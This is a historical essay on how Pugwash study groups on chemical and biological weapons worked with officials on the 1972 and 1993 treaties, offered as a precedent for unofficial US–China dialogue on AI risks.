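# Pugwash chemical and biological warfare study groups as a model for unofficial US–China talks on AI

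## How Pugwash began and took up chemical and biological weapons, 1957–1964

Since 1957, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have brought together scientists and other experts on war and weapons for private meetings. People who want American and Chinese experts to discuss the dangers of AI outside official channels often cite Pugwash as a precedent, because it kept Soviet and Western scientists talking during the Cold War. Pugwash is best known for its work on nuclear weapons, but its members also studied chemical and biological weapons for decades, in contact with officials who worked on the 1972 and 1993 treaties that ban them.

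Diplomats classify talks between rival states by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. In Track II, private experts and former officials talk unofficially, and nobody present can commit a state to anything. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials join them. Pugwash belongs to Track II by its rules, though a Soviet official sat in on the first meeting, and in later decades so many diplomats came to some of its workshops that Track 1.5 describes those better.

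Chemical weapons poison people or animals. Biological weapons spread disease using bacteria, viruses or other microbes. Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, fall between the two. CBW stands for chemical and biological warfare, or for the weapons themselves. In 1957 the main treaty on both was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans their use in war. But its members could still develop, make and stockpile the weapons. Some had joined while reserving a right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised little more than not to use the weapons first. The United States, Japan and Brazil were among the states that had not joined.

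No international body was responsible for investigating when one state accused another of using chemical or biological weapons. This had mattered in the Korean War, when China and North Korea alleged that United Nations forces were using germ weapons. Brock Chisholm, then head of the World Health Organization (WHO), suggested that his agency could help to investigate. The United States preferred the Red Cross, but the Soviet Union vetoed that in the Security Council, and WHO never investigated. Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, traces Pugwash's interest in CBW to the lack of an international body to investigate such allegations. He was a British chemist who had taken part in the Pugwash work on CBW since about its tenth year, and his was the first published narrative of it.

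### The first meeting and its rules

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It urged scientists to meet and assess the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In July 1957, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for such a meeting in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people came from ten countries, including the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Poland, China and Japan. Fifteen were physicists and only four worked in biology or medicine, an imbalance that caused trouble later when the discussions turned to biological weapons.

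Agreeing on a text was hard from the start. The physicist Leo Szilard objected to the closing statement and wanted something sharper. The *Statement of International Meeting* acknowledged that scientists' "opinions on politics are as diverse as those of other men". It also conceded that its signatories, whose claim to be heard rested on technical knowledge, had tried not to aggravate differences between the blocs, for instance by not stressing technical points that one side would not welcome.

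The working rules took shape around this first meeting and have changed little. Participants are invited as individuals and do not speak for governments. Outsiders may attend only some plenary sessions. Nobody may disclose who said or did what without the express consent of the person concerned. A small Continuing Committee, chaired by Russell, decided whom to invite. It often relied on word of mouth, according to Kraft and Sachse (2020) in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. After a meeting, participants would ideally pass findings discreetly to their governments through their own political contacts.

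The ban on attribution makes it hard to tell whether Pugwash meetings influenced governments. If a minister took an idea home from a meeting, no other participant could say so without the minister's permission. Claims of influence therefore rely on memoirs, government archives as they open, and a good deal of inference. In 1998 the CBW records had barely begun to open. Perry Robinson called his own conclusions "no more than tentative and provisional", and there is further reason for caution because he was judging an enterprise he belonged to.

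The meetings were confidential, but people with government ties still attended. Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, came to the first meeting as an interpreter and then attended every conference up to 1965. According to Perry Robinson, people throughout Pugwash generally assumed that he was a KGB officer; Pavlichenko must have known this and did nothing to correct it. The leaders had to watch for manipulation by Moscow while critics in the West called them naive, or communist stooges. They were careful even with the word "peace", which many Westerners heard as Soviet propaganda. Kraft and Sachse add that senior British and American members tried to bring in scientists with ties to the political establishment. These scientists made the group look less partisan and had useful political contacts.

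### The 1959 conference

The manifesto used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which already covered CBW in United Nations usage. But there is no sign of the subject in Pugwash discussions until the third conference, at Kitzbühel, Austria, in September 1958, where several speakers warned about how fast these weapons were developing. The Continuing Committee decided to hold a separate conference on them.

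Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist and epidemiologist on the staff of WHO, did much of the planning. He had told a science journalist about his worries over nuclear, chemical and biological war. The journalist sent him to Pugwash, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, its Secretary-General, invited him to Kitzbühel. WHO let him take part unofficially. Chisholm, who had by then retired from WHO, already attended Pugwash meetings regularly, and his successor also supported the work. Perry Robinson credits Kaplan with largely instigating the CBW work and with leading it, out of public view, for the next four decades.

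In March 1959 Rotblat asked possible participants, on behalf of the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959), whether they would come. He proposed to examine CBW both as weapons of mass destruction and as a source of international tension, since smaller countries might be able to make them. The discussions were to be "completely private", with a public statement at the end if the group could agree on one. In a circular that month, the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) wrote of striving for political and national balance. Rotblat's list of 29 scientists fell short of that, with 13 names under the United States, two under the Soviet Union and one, Tang Fei-Fang, under China.

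The Fifth Pugwash Conference met in Pugwash from 24 to 29 August 1959, again at Eaton's expense, with 26 participants. According to Perry Robinson, it was the first time since the Cold War began that scientists from East and West with relevant expertise had met internationally to discuss CBW. The US Army Chemical Corps was then running a publicity campaign to persuade Congress and the press that such weapons were effective and humane, and Russell attacked the campaign's aims in his opening message. Perry Robinson argues that the conference was not merely counter-propaganda, because the campaign had hardly started when the Kitzbühel participants first raised the subject.

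The papers support him to some extent, because they made new information public. The boldest came from Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet physical chemist long connected to his country's chemical warfare preparations. He disclosed technical data on chemical weapons that Western governments still classified as secret. Perry Robinson calls this a remarkable act but does not say whether Dubinin had permission, or from whom.

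Kaplan recalled that four biologists drafted most of the final statement: he, Theodor Rosebury and André Lwoff supplied the main parts, and Bentley Glass combined them. The participants went through the draft in two plenary sessions and adopted it unanimously. It then appeared in *Nature* with 26 signatories, under the title *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists* (Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues, 1959). Only eight of the signatories were on Rotblat's March list. Four were Soviet, including Pavlichenko, and none was Chinese.

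They worried most that any nation, with or without nuclear weapons, might produce CBW. They also wrote that, however hard it might be to control atomic weapons, controlling chemical and biological ones by any system of inspection "seems incomparably more difficult". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and conspicuous plants, while a laboratory that grows dangerous microbes for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon.

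Having more or less given up on inspection, the conference made two recommendations that did not depend on it:

- All states should renounce any use of CBW, for instance by joining the Geneva Protocol and by withdrawing the reservations that allowed retaliation.
- Governments should end official secrecy over research in microbiology, toxicology, pharmacology and chemical biology, because secrecy feeds the fear that a rival is preparing something.

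To promote openness, the participants proposed either a scientific committee like the United Nations' existing one on radiation or a permanent UN scientific commission on CBW. Such a body could also investigate impartially when one country accused another of using the weapons, a mechanism that was missing during the Korean War.

The call for openness was the more original of the two recommendations and the easier to attack. That September, a Western scientist who declined to endorse the statement told Rotblat that nobody could enforce an agreement to relax secrecy. He argued that Western laboratories already published far more than Soviet ones, so a futile campaign against secret research would turn into propaganda that hurt mainly the West. The objection is fair, and the statement has no real answer to it. The participants could point to Dubinin's own candour, but not to a policy of openness.

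The conference did not request further work, and nobody submitted a formal paper on CBW to a Pugwash conference for the next four years.

### From statements to a study group

Pugwash changed in those four years as arms control, a new way of thinking about weapons, spread among its Western participants. Advocates of disarmament held that armament as such endangers security, and governments had long used disarmament talks for posturing. Arms controllers rejected that premise. They wanted to constrain the developments in weapons technology that would make everyone less safe, and they saw little use in grand declarations.

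The two styles came into conflict at the eighth conference, at Stowe in Vermont in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Several Americans could not endorse the final statement, among them Robert Bowie, Donald Brennan, Amrom Katz and Henry Kissinger, later President Nixon's national security adviser. Perry Robinson suggests that this was perhaps a turning point away from public statements. State Department papers from 1960 and 1961 give his suggestion some support. American officials were growing impatient with what they saw as a propagandist faction in Pugwash, and one official, Walt Rostow, wanted "serious discussions between technicians". By then, some of the American and Soviet participants had begun to hold private bilateral talks.

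In the October 1963 issue of the Pugwash Continuing Committee's *Pugwash Newsletter*, Rotblat, as editor, ran an item titled "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" By then the biologists had found more practical work. At the eleventh conference, in Dubrovnik on 20–25 September 1963, Ivan Málek of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences and Karel Raska, a Czech epidemiologist at WHO, argued in a joint paper that biological weapons were easier to get than nuclear ones, that people we would now call terrorists might use them, and that no country could protect its population well. They called for talks on a disarmament agreement.

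The more fruitful discussions took place on the beach, where Kaplan and Málek talked with Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Herbert Marcovich of France, Ole Maaløe of Denmark and Alexander Rich of the United States. Meselson had just visited the arms control agency of the Western European Union, a defence pact, in Paris and asked about rumours of West German work on biological weapons. The agency was already sending small teams to laboratories periodically, on a voluntary basis, to look at production records and research trends. The 1959 conference had thought this kind of inspection close to hopeless. The group proposed trying it in a few countries from Eastern, Western and non-aligned Europe. If it worked, it might support a treaty, for Europe first and perhaps for the superpowers later.

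This was a trial inspection, a practice visit that shows whether checking is feasible before any treaty requires it. Kaplan, Maaløe and Málek worked the idea into a paper with Carl-Göran Hedén of Sweden and John Humphrey of Britain, and took it to the thirteenth conference, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, on 13–19 September 1964. The agenda had no place for biological weapons. The organisers convened a special working group anyway, and 16 of the 74 people at the conference joined it, with Málek as rapporteur. It made six recommendations:

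1. Set up a study group to work out what an inspection scheme for biological weapons would need, and what investigators would need when one state accused another. Limit the trial to a few Central European countries from East, West and the non-aligned.
2. Run the group under Pugwash, and have it report to the next conference.
3. Ask the Continuing Committee to treat the group as a priority when seeking money from the peace research institute that Sweden was planning.
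4. Start with six to eight members, who would then draw up a wider panel of collaborators.
5. Begin with microbiological weapons only, and apply the lessons to chemical and radiological ones afterwards.
6. Take up chemical and radiological weapons at a future Pugwash conference.

Dubinin raised doubts at the final plenary, and afterwards he, Kaplan, Málek and another Soviet scientist rewrote parts of the text. The original paper had suggested that members work for two months at a stretch. The working group preferred to meet for a couple of days every few months, with work to do in between, a schedule that busy laboratory heads could manage.

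The Pugwash leadership accepted the recommendations and created two study groups, one on European security and one on biological warfare. A study group was a standing body on one subject, with a steering committee, repeated small workshops and its own research projects. The biological warfare group, which dates from 1964, was separate from the 1959 conference and from the series of chemical workshops that began in 1974.

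Perry Robinson gives two reasons why biology got its own group, both partly his own reconstruction. The first is that biological weapons were within reach of many more states than nuclear weapons were, as the West German rumours reminded everyone. Nuclear arms control could be treated as a matter between Washington and Moscow, so the private US–Soviet talks suited it, but talks between only two countries on biological weapons would have left out most of the countries that mattered. The second is that a small group drawn from many countries could avoid the speech-making of the big conferences.

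The other reason was that physicists dominated Pugwash, and they tended to assume that what would work for missiles and warheads would work for everything else. In August 1962, at the Ninth Conference in Cambridge, England, a working group had agreed that the procedures planned for eliminating nuclear weapons "would also be adequate" for chemical and biological ones. Three years earlier, the biologists and chemists at the Fifth Conference had reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

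## The biological warfare study group, the 1972 treaty and its violation

The biological warfare study group met seven times between September 1964 and May 1969, if the working group at Karlovy Vary counts as the first meeting. Each meeting had 12 to 26 participants, and 64 people from 16 countries took part in all. Three years after the last meeting, governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for signature. It bans developing, making and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The group had set out to study inspection, but the treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union violated the treaty from the day it took effect.

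### Inspections, microbes and Swedish money

A steering committee centred on Kaplan ran the group. The Pugwash leadership controlled the agenda and invitations for every Pugwash meeting, so the committee had to advise it on which subjects were worth discussing and whom to invite. Perry Robinson thinks the committee sometimes showed remarkable foresight and at other times "might just as well have left everything to chance". Its members were European and American, and no Soviet scientist joined until 1974. At the workshops, the group's members raised new subjects, exposed their research to criticism and, perhaps most usefully, got to know officials. Between workshops they worked on research projects, the group's original purpose.

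Pugwash struggled to pay for the research because it had little money and work on weapons policy needs data that governments and companies guard. Sweden was planning a peace research institute to mark 150 years of peace, and it asked Pugwash, among others, for advice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in July 1966 with generous funding from the Swedish parliament. Its first director, Robert Neild, was an economist from the British Treasury and a Pugwash member. SIPRI's support suited both sides, because Pugwash needed a sponsor and the new institute wanted an international project that was already running.

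Sweden had reason to support the work, since its General Staff wanted help with a campaign to reaffirm and extend the Geneva Protocol. In February 1967 the Swedish government also proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva discuss CBW, and those talks began in 1968.

The trial inspections came first. The idea had attracted serious interest in Czechoslovakia, then in Sweden, Denmark and Austria, and in October 1965 the group met in Stockholm to plan the inspections in detail, with Hedén as coordinator. A senior official from the Western European Union's arms control agency, whose laboratory visits had inspired the scheme, came to give practical advice, particularly on what to ask a laboratory in a questionnaire before the inspectors arrived. SIPRI then sponsored trial inspections in different parts of Europe. These could show whether a laboratory would tolerate inspectors and what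 inspectors would need to see, but because the hosts were willing, the trials could hardly show whether inspectors would catch a government with something to hide.

In a second project, the group looked for ways to detect and identify microbes quickly. It hoped that if scientists from several countries developed the methods together, governments would have less reason to do such research inside their armed forces. Rolf Björnerstedt, who came from Swedish defence science and soon became SIPRI's acting director, coordinated the project. The symposium that was to launch it never took place, though some of the symposium papers went to the group's 1967 meeting. SIPRI added a third project about a possible ban on testing biological weapons.

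At the Stockholm meeting the group had recommended that SIPRI take over its work entirely. A year later, because the work had political aims, the group still wanted to keep its direct link to the Pugwash leadership and to review SIPRI's interim reports. But once SIPRI had its own staff, SIPRI did not want a supervisor. By 1970 so many members were working with SIPRI, or with Kaplan on a WHO report about the health effects of CBW, that the group saw little point in meeting.

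About 90 people from 19 countries contributed to SIPRI's project over five years. The project's main product was the six-volume *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, published between 1971 and 1975. The volumes came late for the BWC negotiators, but SIPRI had been sending draft chapters to delegations since late 1968. SIPRI told its writers to imagine a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation as their reader, because rich countries could do such research themselves.

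### One treaty or two

Pugwash members disagreed about whether to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. In April 1965 a working group at the Pugwash conference in Venice, which included several members of the study group, argued that chemical and biological agents form a "continuous spectrum" from the temporarily disabling to the highly lethal. It warned that if an army used any of them, the whole range might come into use. Six months later in Stockholm, the study group decided to leave chemical weapons aside because it thought they were too well established for governments to agree on worthwhile limits soon. Biological weapons were less developed, and a ban on them looked achievable.

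American use of herbicides and irritant gases in the Vietnam War reopened the question, and in September 1967 the Pugwash conference at Ronneby, Sweden, urged the group to take up chemical warfare. The group did so, and had changed its name to the CBW Study Group by its last meeting. SIPRI also broadened its project and hired Perry Robinson, then training as a patent lawyer, to organise a symposium on chemical warfare in August 1968.

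SIPRI later publicly opposed separating chemical from biological weapons in the Geneva talks. It knew that no chemical treaty was possible while the United States was using chemicals in Vietnam, but it feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would amount to condoning chemical warfare. Many people saw SIPRI's position as anti-Western.

The study group was right about what governments would accept, as they agreed on a biological treaty in 1972 but needed another two decades to agree on a chemical one. SIPRI was right that the delay would do harm, since states could lawfully build chemical weapons in the meantime and Iraq used mustard gas in its war with Iran. Its worst fear did not come true, though. Article IX of the BWC obliges members to negotiate a chemical treaty in good faith, and the ban on toxins partly covers chemical warfare.

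### From Meselson to Nixon

Policy transfer is the passage of ideas or information from unofficial talks to government decision-makers. Perry Robinson claims that the work on biological weapons produced two cases of it, one in Washington and one in London, and wonders whether the BWC would have come about without them. He is the main source for both cases, but he is not independent, because he took part in the work himself. He joined in 1968, so he must have heard about earlier events from others. Meselson, the central figure in the Washington case, commented on his drafts. According to The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19*, the two men led scientists' efforts to control CBW for almost half a century.

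In May 1967 the study group met at Mariánské Lázně in Czechoslovakia, where Kissinger was attending a workshop of the Pugwash group on European security. Outside the biological workshop, Meselson introduced him to the case for controlling biological weapons, a subject Meselson had begun to study in the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Perry Robinson calls this Kissinger's first exposure to serious arms-control thinking on the subject, but acknowledges that he had others before Nixon's decisions.

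The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) gives a different account, in which Nixon asked Kissinger to look into the matter and Kissinger then ran into Meselson at an airport. Both meetings may have happened, since they are placed in different years. But Meselson and Kissinger were colleagues at Harvard, so Meselson could probably have reached him without Pugwash or a chance meeting.

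The evidence for 1969 is much firmer, but it mostly concerns other organisations. On 25 July the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Salk Institute, a biology research centre, held a one-day meeting on CBW, which Meselson co-chaired. The 29 participants included Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff who later assembled the papers for Nixon's decision. The institute's president, Joseph Slater (1969), sent Kissinger a summary in August. The participants thought that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. They were very interested in a proposal by James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States renounce them on its own. They were more tolerant of chemical weapons and accepted that a limited stock in Europe might be a reasonable deterrent. Kissinger replied that the government's review was well under way and would consider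 their suggestions.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced all offensive preparations for biological warfare, ordered the destruction of the stocks, and said he would submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. Meselson rang Kissinger that evening and asked whether a paper he had sent had been useful. According to a White House note of the call, filed with Slater's letter, Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together. The note is good evidence that Meselson had access, but weaker evidence that he changed anyone's mind, since Kissinger had good reason to be gracious to a scientist who had just praised the decision to two newspapers.

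The case for Meselson's influence is stronger on toxins. Nixon's announcement had left their status open, and in January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper on what the policy should be. He argued that the United States had little military need for toxin weapons and would be worse off if poorer countries acquired them, and that people would doubt Nixon's sincerity if he gave up disease as a weapon but kept the poisons that cause it. Kissinger passed the paper to his staff, who summarised it for him before a meeting with Meselson scheduled for 11 February. Nixon renounced toxins that month. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson alone with the decision, which probably overstates his role, but Nixon did go against military advice. Meselson later recalled that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of toxin weapons however they were made, and that the defence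 secretary wanted to keep those made chemically.

There are simpler explanations for the main decision of November 1969. In *nixon decision of 1969*, an email exchange with Meselson, the journalist David Hoffman (2010) asked why Nixon made it. Meselson answered that even the Office of the Secretary of Defense had told Nixon there was little need for biological weapons. He thought Nixon believed the weapons would make the world less manageable and American security less predictable. Guhin told Hoffman that the decision rested on larger considerations than weapons test results.

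The Vietnam War also mattered. Mishaps and revelations had drawn public attention to the American weapons programmes, and the administration was not ready to give up tear gas or herbicides during the war. Giving up biological weapons would have been a much easier concession. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter, who said Meselson was responsible for the BWC "more than any other person in the world". Meselson's account in the emails is more modest and fits the documents better.

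### Mulley and the British draft

The evidence for the London route is thinner. Perry Robinson writes that British ministers in contact with SIPRI heard about the trial inspections and the detection research, and were encouraged to propose a separate biological treaty. On 12 July 1968 the cabinet discussed the first British paper on the subject. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, said progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Perry Robinson takes this from the diary of another minister, Barbara Castle. The hope was that if the Americans joined a biological treaty, they would find it harder to stay outside the Protocol, which is what eventually happened. Britain presented its paper in Geneva that August and a draft treaty the following year.

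If this account is right, people connected with SIPRI privately encouraged the separation that SIPRI later opposed in public. But Perry Robinson cites no document for the contacts and does not say who spoke to Mulley or when. He also says the British initiative was already planned when the encouragement came. Mulley's argument in cabinet was about American policy and did not depend on a trial inspection. Britain had other reasons to act. Peace groups were campaigning against CBW at home, and by the end of the 1960s the country had given up its own biological weapons programme, so it would lose little from a ban. Pugwash and SIPRI may have given ministers more confidence in the idea, but there is no evidence that the idea came from them.

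### A treaty without inspection

The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological treaty until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. According to Milton Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification of compliance from the British draft. Leitenberg had written a study for SIPRI's CBW project decades before he became a historian of the Soviet programme.

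The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They hold review conferences, but they did not start negotiating legally binding ways to check compliance until 1995.

Perry Robinson says that Washington and Moscow accepted the lack of verification for quite different reasons, but he does not give them. The United States had already given up the weapons and thought them of little military value, so it could presumably tolerate some risk that others would cheat. The Soviet Union was about to enlarge its programme and had obvious reasons to keep inspectors out.

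In February 1971, Pugwash held a symposium in Geneva for 25 specialists from nine countries and three people from WHO, on a monitoring system that had come out of SIPRI's detection work. By then, the governments negotiating the treaty were already deciding against any serious verification, so the scientists' research had little chance of affecting the text. SIPRI wound down its technical work on biological weapons and turned to international cooperation in peaceful microbiology, which Article X of the BWC encourages.

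### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg says that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the BWC opened for signature. Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (2016), dates the decision to some time between 1969 and 1971. He and Leitenberg had earlier written a long history of the programme. Because the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret, they relied heavily on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists, few of whom had known what Soviet leaders had said.

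Many of these scientists named Yuri Ovchinnikov as the man who had won over the leadership. He was a gifted biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970 and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and he wanted money for modern genetics. He reportedly complained that the Central Committee would not pay for medicines, then added, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." In 1970 or early 1971 he is said to have sent the committee a memorandum calling for biological weapons based on the new genetic methods.

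The story of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected. He had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy. He was certain that Ovchinnikov had the backing of senior academicians, including the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh.

Ovchinnikov did not make the decision. In Zilinskas's view, the military's General Staff made the final decision on new weapons, and it was worried about both the United States, which it thought was ahead in the arms race, and China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Still, scientists did more than carry out orders. Ovchinnikov used his access to political leaders to get a weapons programme, and Pugwash relied on scientists with the same kind of access.

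There seems to be no published evidence that any scientist in the Soviet biological programme attended Pugwash meetings, but some may have. The programme was secret, and Perry Robinson left his lists of participants out of the paper he circulated, though he offered them on request. Pugwash also did not exclude people with ties to weapons work, such as Dubinin, who attended in 1959. The two routes of influence that Perry Robinson claims both lead to Western capitals, and he describes no comparable route to the people in Moscow who decided on biological weapons.

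A different Pugwash participant, Rosebury, did help the Soviet programme, though surely unintentionally. He had worked in the American programme during the Second World War and later helped draft the 1959 statement. Leitenberg writes that Soviet scientists learned from two books Rosebury published about the field. The books came out before Pugwash existed, but the Soviet use of them shows a risk of the scientific openness that the 1959 conference recommended.

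The Soviet government did not trust Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of officials on a tour of former American weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the tour was superficial.

American agencies had given the Soviets a reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets falsely that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

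It is unclear whether this deception influenced the Soviet decision. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not, and he notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. But those papers begin about fifteen years after the decision, so this is weak evidence. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists of the book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the campaign "may have reinforced" an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The two judgements are compatible, because the messages could have strengthened a suspicion without changing what Moscow did.

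*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme grew to nearly 50 scientific institutes and production facilities, besides the military ones. They worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments did not learn the programme's full size until insiders defected. Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, left in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in the autumn of 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013).

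After Pasechnik's defection, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Leitenberg writes that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to let foreign experts visit its military biological facilities. Talks on arranging the visits lasted until 1996 and ended without agreement. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

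## The chemical warfare study group and the 1993 treaty, 1974 to today

In August 1973, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, a working group at the Pugwash conference in Aulanko, Finland, returned to chemical weapons. It proposed a new study group to help the disarmament negotiators in Geneva. In July 1974, Washington and Moscow announced that they would prepare a "joint initiative" on the chemical treaty that the BWC called for. But Perry Robinson writes that by the mid-1970s governments had largely turned their attention elsewhere.

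The Finnish Pugwash Group, led by the radiochemist Jorma Miettinen, hosted the study group's first meeting in Helsinki in April 1974. The study group recommended a series of small specialised meetings until there was a treaty banning chemical weapons. That took 18 years, during which the group held 25 meetings with 312 participants from 38 countries. Its steering committee now had a Soviet member, the organic chemist Oleg Reutov. SIPRI published some of the group's work but no longer wanted to do as much research as before, so the group had to find other institutes to work with.

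### Checking factories without exposing their secrets

A ban on chemical weapons is hard to check because ordinary companies make and sell some of the ingredients for peaceful purposes. Inspectors need to confirm that a plant is not supplying a weapons programme, while the company needs assurance that they will not pass its processes or customer list to a competitor. The study group therefore looked for inspection methods that would reveal as little as possible about legitimate business.

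The study group began by examining whether company records could help inspectors detect nerve agent production. The Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City had developed a scheme of "phosphorus accountancy" for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wanted to know what foreigners, and the West European chemical industry in particular, would think of it. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, so if a company's records show that more phosphorus came in than left in legitimate products, inspectors have a reason to ask questions. An international working party that SIPRI had set up finished its study of the scheme under the Pugwash group. The scheme depends on honest records and cannot detect mustard gas, which contains no phosphorus.

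The group also studied monitoring from outside, with instruments near a plant or at some distance from it, so that inspectors might not need to go in. Analysing samples was a further problem, because samples taken in the field are dirty and dilute, and a government accused of cheating will dispute the result if two laboratories disagree about what is in them. The Finnish foreign ministry was supporting a research project on verification that had grown out of the Finnish Pugwash Group. Through the study group, this project and the Dutch chemical defence laboratories at Rijswijk organised comparisons in which laboratories tested their methods on chemical agents, their ingredients and their breakdown products. The comparisons led to the Finnish "Blue Books", a series of handbooks on analysing samples for verification.

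Perry Robinson thought the work on inspecting plants was more obviously valuable. Shell, Bayer, Bayer's American subsidiary Chemagro, and Albright & Wilson had cooperated from early on, at first through SIPRI. The group made trial visits to plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979 and Switzerland in 1982. A visit to East Germany, postponed in 1980, took place in 1987. It was the only one in the Soviet bloc, so until then the group was learning what Western and neutral companies would accept. Because the hosts had volunteered, the visits had the same limits as the biological trials of the 1960s.

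The visits prepared people for inspection. Perry Robinson thinks the planning and consultation beforehand mattered even more, because industry leaders learned what a treaty would require of their companies. The Geneva conference later encouraged its member states to hold their own trial inspections, and the study group gave experts a place to compare the results.

The group also did some work, on a smaller scale, on medical defence against chemical weapons, hoping that cooperation there would reduce secrecy. At the urging of its Yugoslav members, it held round tables alongside professional congresses on toxicology in 1974, pharmacology in 1975 and occupational medicine in 1978.

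### The thiodiglycol study

The best example of Pugwash research affecting a treaty concerns thiodiglycol, which Iraq had been buying on the world market to make mustard gas. The chemical also has ordinary uses, such as dissolving materials in the textile industry and making various commercial chemicals, so a treaty could hardly ban it. But ignoring it would have missed one of the main ways Iraq had armed itself.

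With SIPRI, the study group investigated who normally produced and used thiodiglycol around the world. Without this baseline, nobody could tell a suspicious order from a routine one. The group then used the findings to compare the verification methods in the "rolling text", the draft treaty that negotiators kept revising. These methods had to show both that companies were not making weapons and that nobody was diverting their products to people who were. The researchers met twice in Geneva in 1990, with just over 20 people each time. The January meeting ended the day before the study group opened a general workshop in the same city, which 65 people from 25 countries attended. SIPRI published the results of the research in 1991.

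According to Perry Robinson, the study had "concrete influence" on the choice between these methods and on the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals that determine how closely inspectors watch a plant. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those industry makes in large quantities. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, which falls between them. He does not say which entries the study changed, so its effect is hard to measure. But the study answered a question negotiators were facing at the time, whereas SIPRI's work on detecting microbes had come too late.

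### The negotiators move in

Serious multilateral negotiations on a chemical treaty began only in 1984. Diplomats who had never dealt with chemical warfare had to learn about it, and the study group was a convenient place to do so. The group had long sent papers to delegations in Geneva. Now it moved most of its workshops there and focused them on the issues holding up the talks. Attendance grew from ten at the August 1976 workshop in Mühlhausen, East Germany, to 66 at the January 1988 workshop in Geneva.

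By the time negotiators agreed on a text in late summer 1992, the workshops had become Track 1.5, and members of national negotiating teams outnumbered the kind of participants who had attended earlier. Perry Robinson adds that the group offered governments a private channel to each other, and that they seem to have used it occasionally.

Members of several national Pugwash groups, especially the Japanese one, disliked how close the study group had come to governments. They thought scientists compromised themselves morally by working with officials. During the Cold War, some Western officials, notably French ones, felt much the same about working with Pugwash. Perry Robinson accepts that ties to governments could weaken the movement's independence and that governments sometimes tried to use the movement for leverage.

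### What the treaty requires, and why governments agreed to it

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, which reservations to the Geneva Protocol had allowed. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon against people or animals, whether or not it appears in the treaty's schedules. Members must destroy their existing weapons, make violations a crime under their own laws, and allow inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to visit sites that include private chemical plants. The rules apply equally to all members, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows five states to keep their weapons.

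Governments had strong reasons, unrelated to Pugwash, to agree on a treaty. United Nations investigators established that Iraq was using mustard gas in its war with Iran, and in January 1989 a conference of 149 states in Paris reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that Moscow would accept mandatory challenge inspections, which let one state demand a visit to a site in another. With the Cold War ending, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks.

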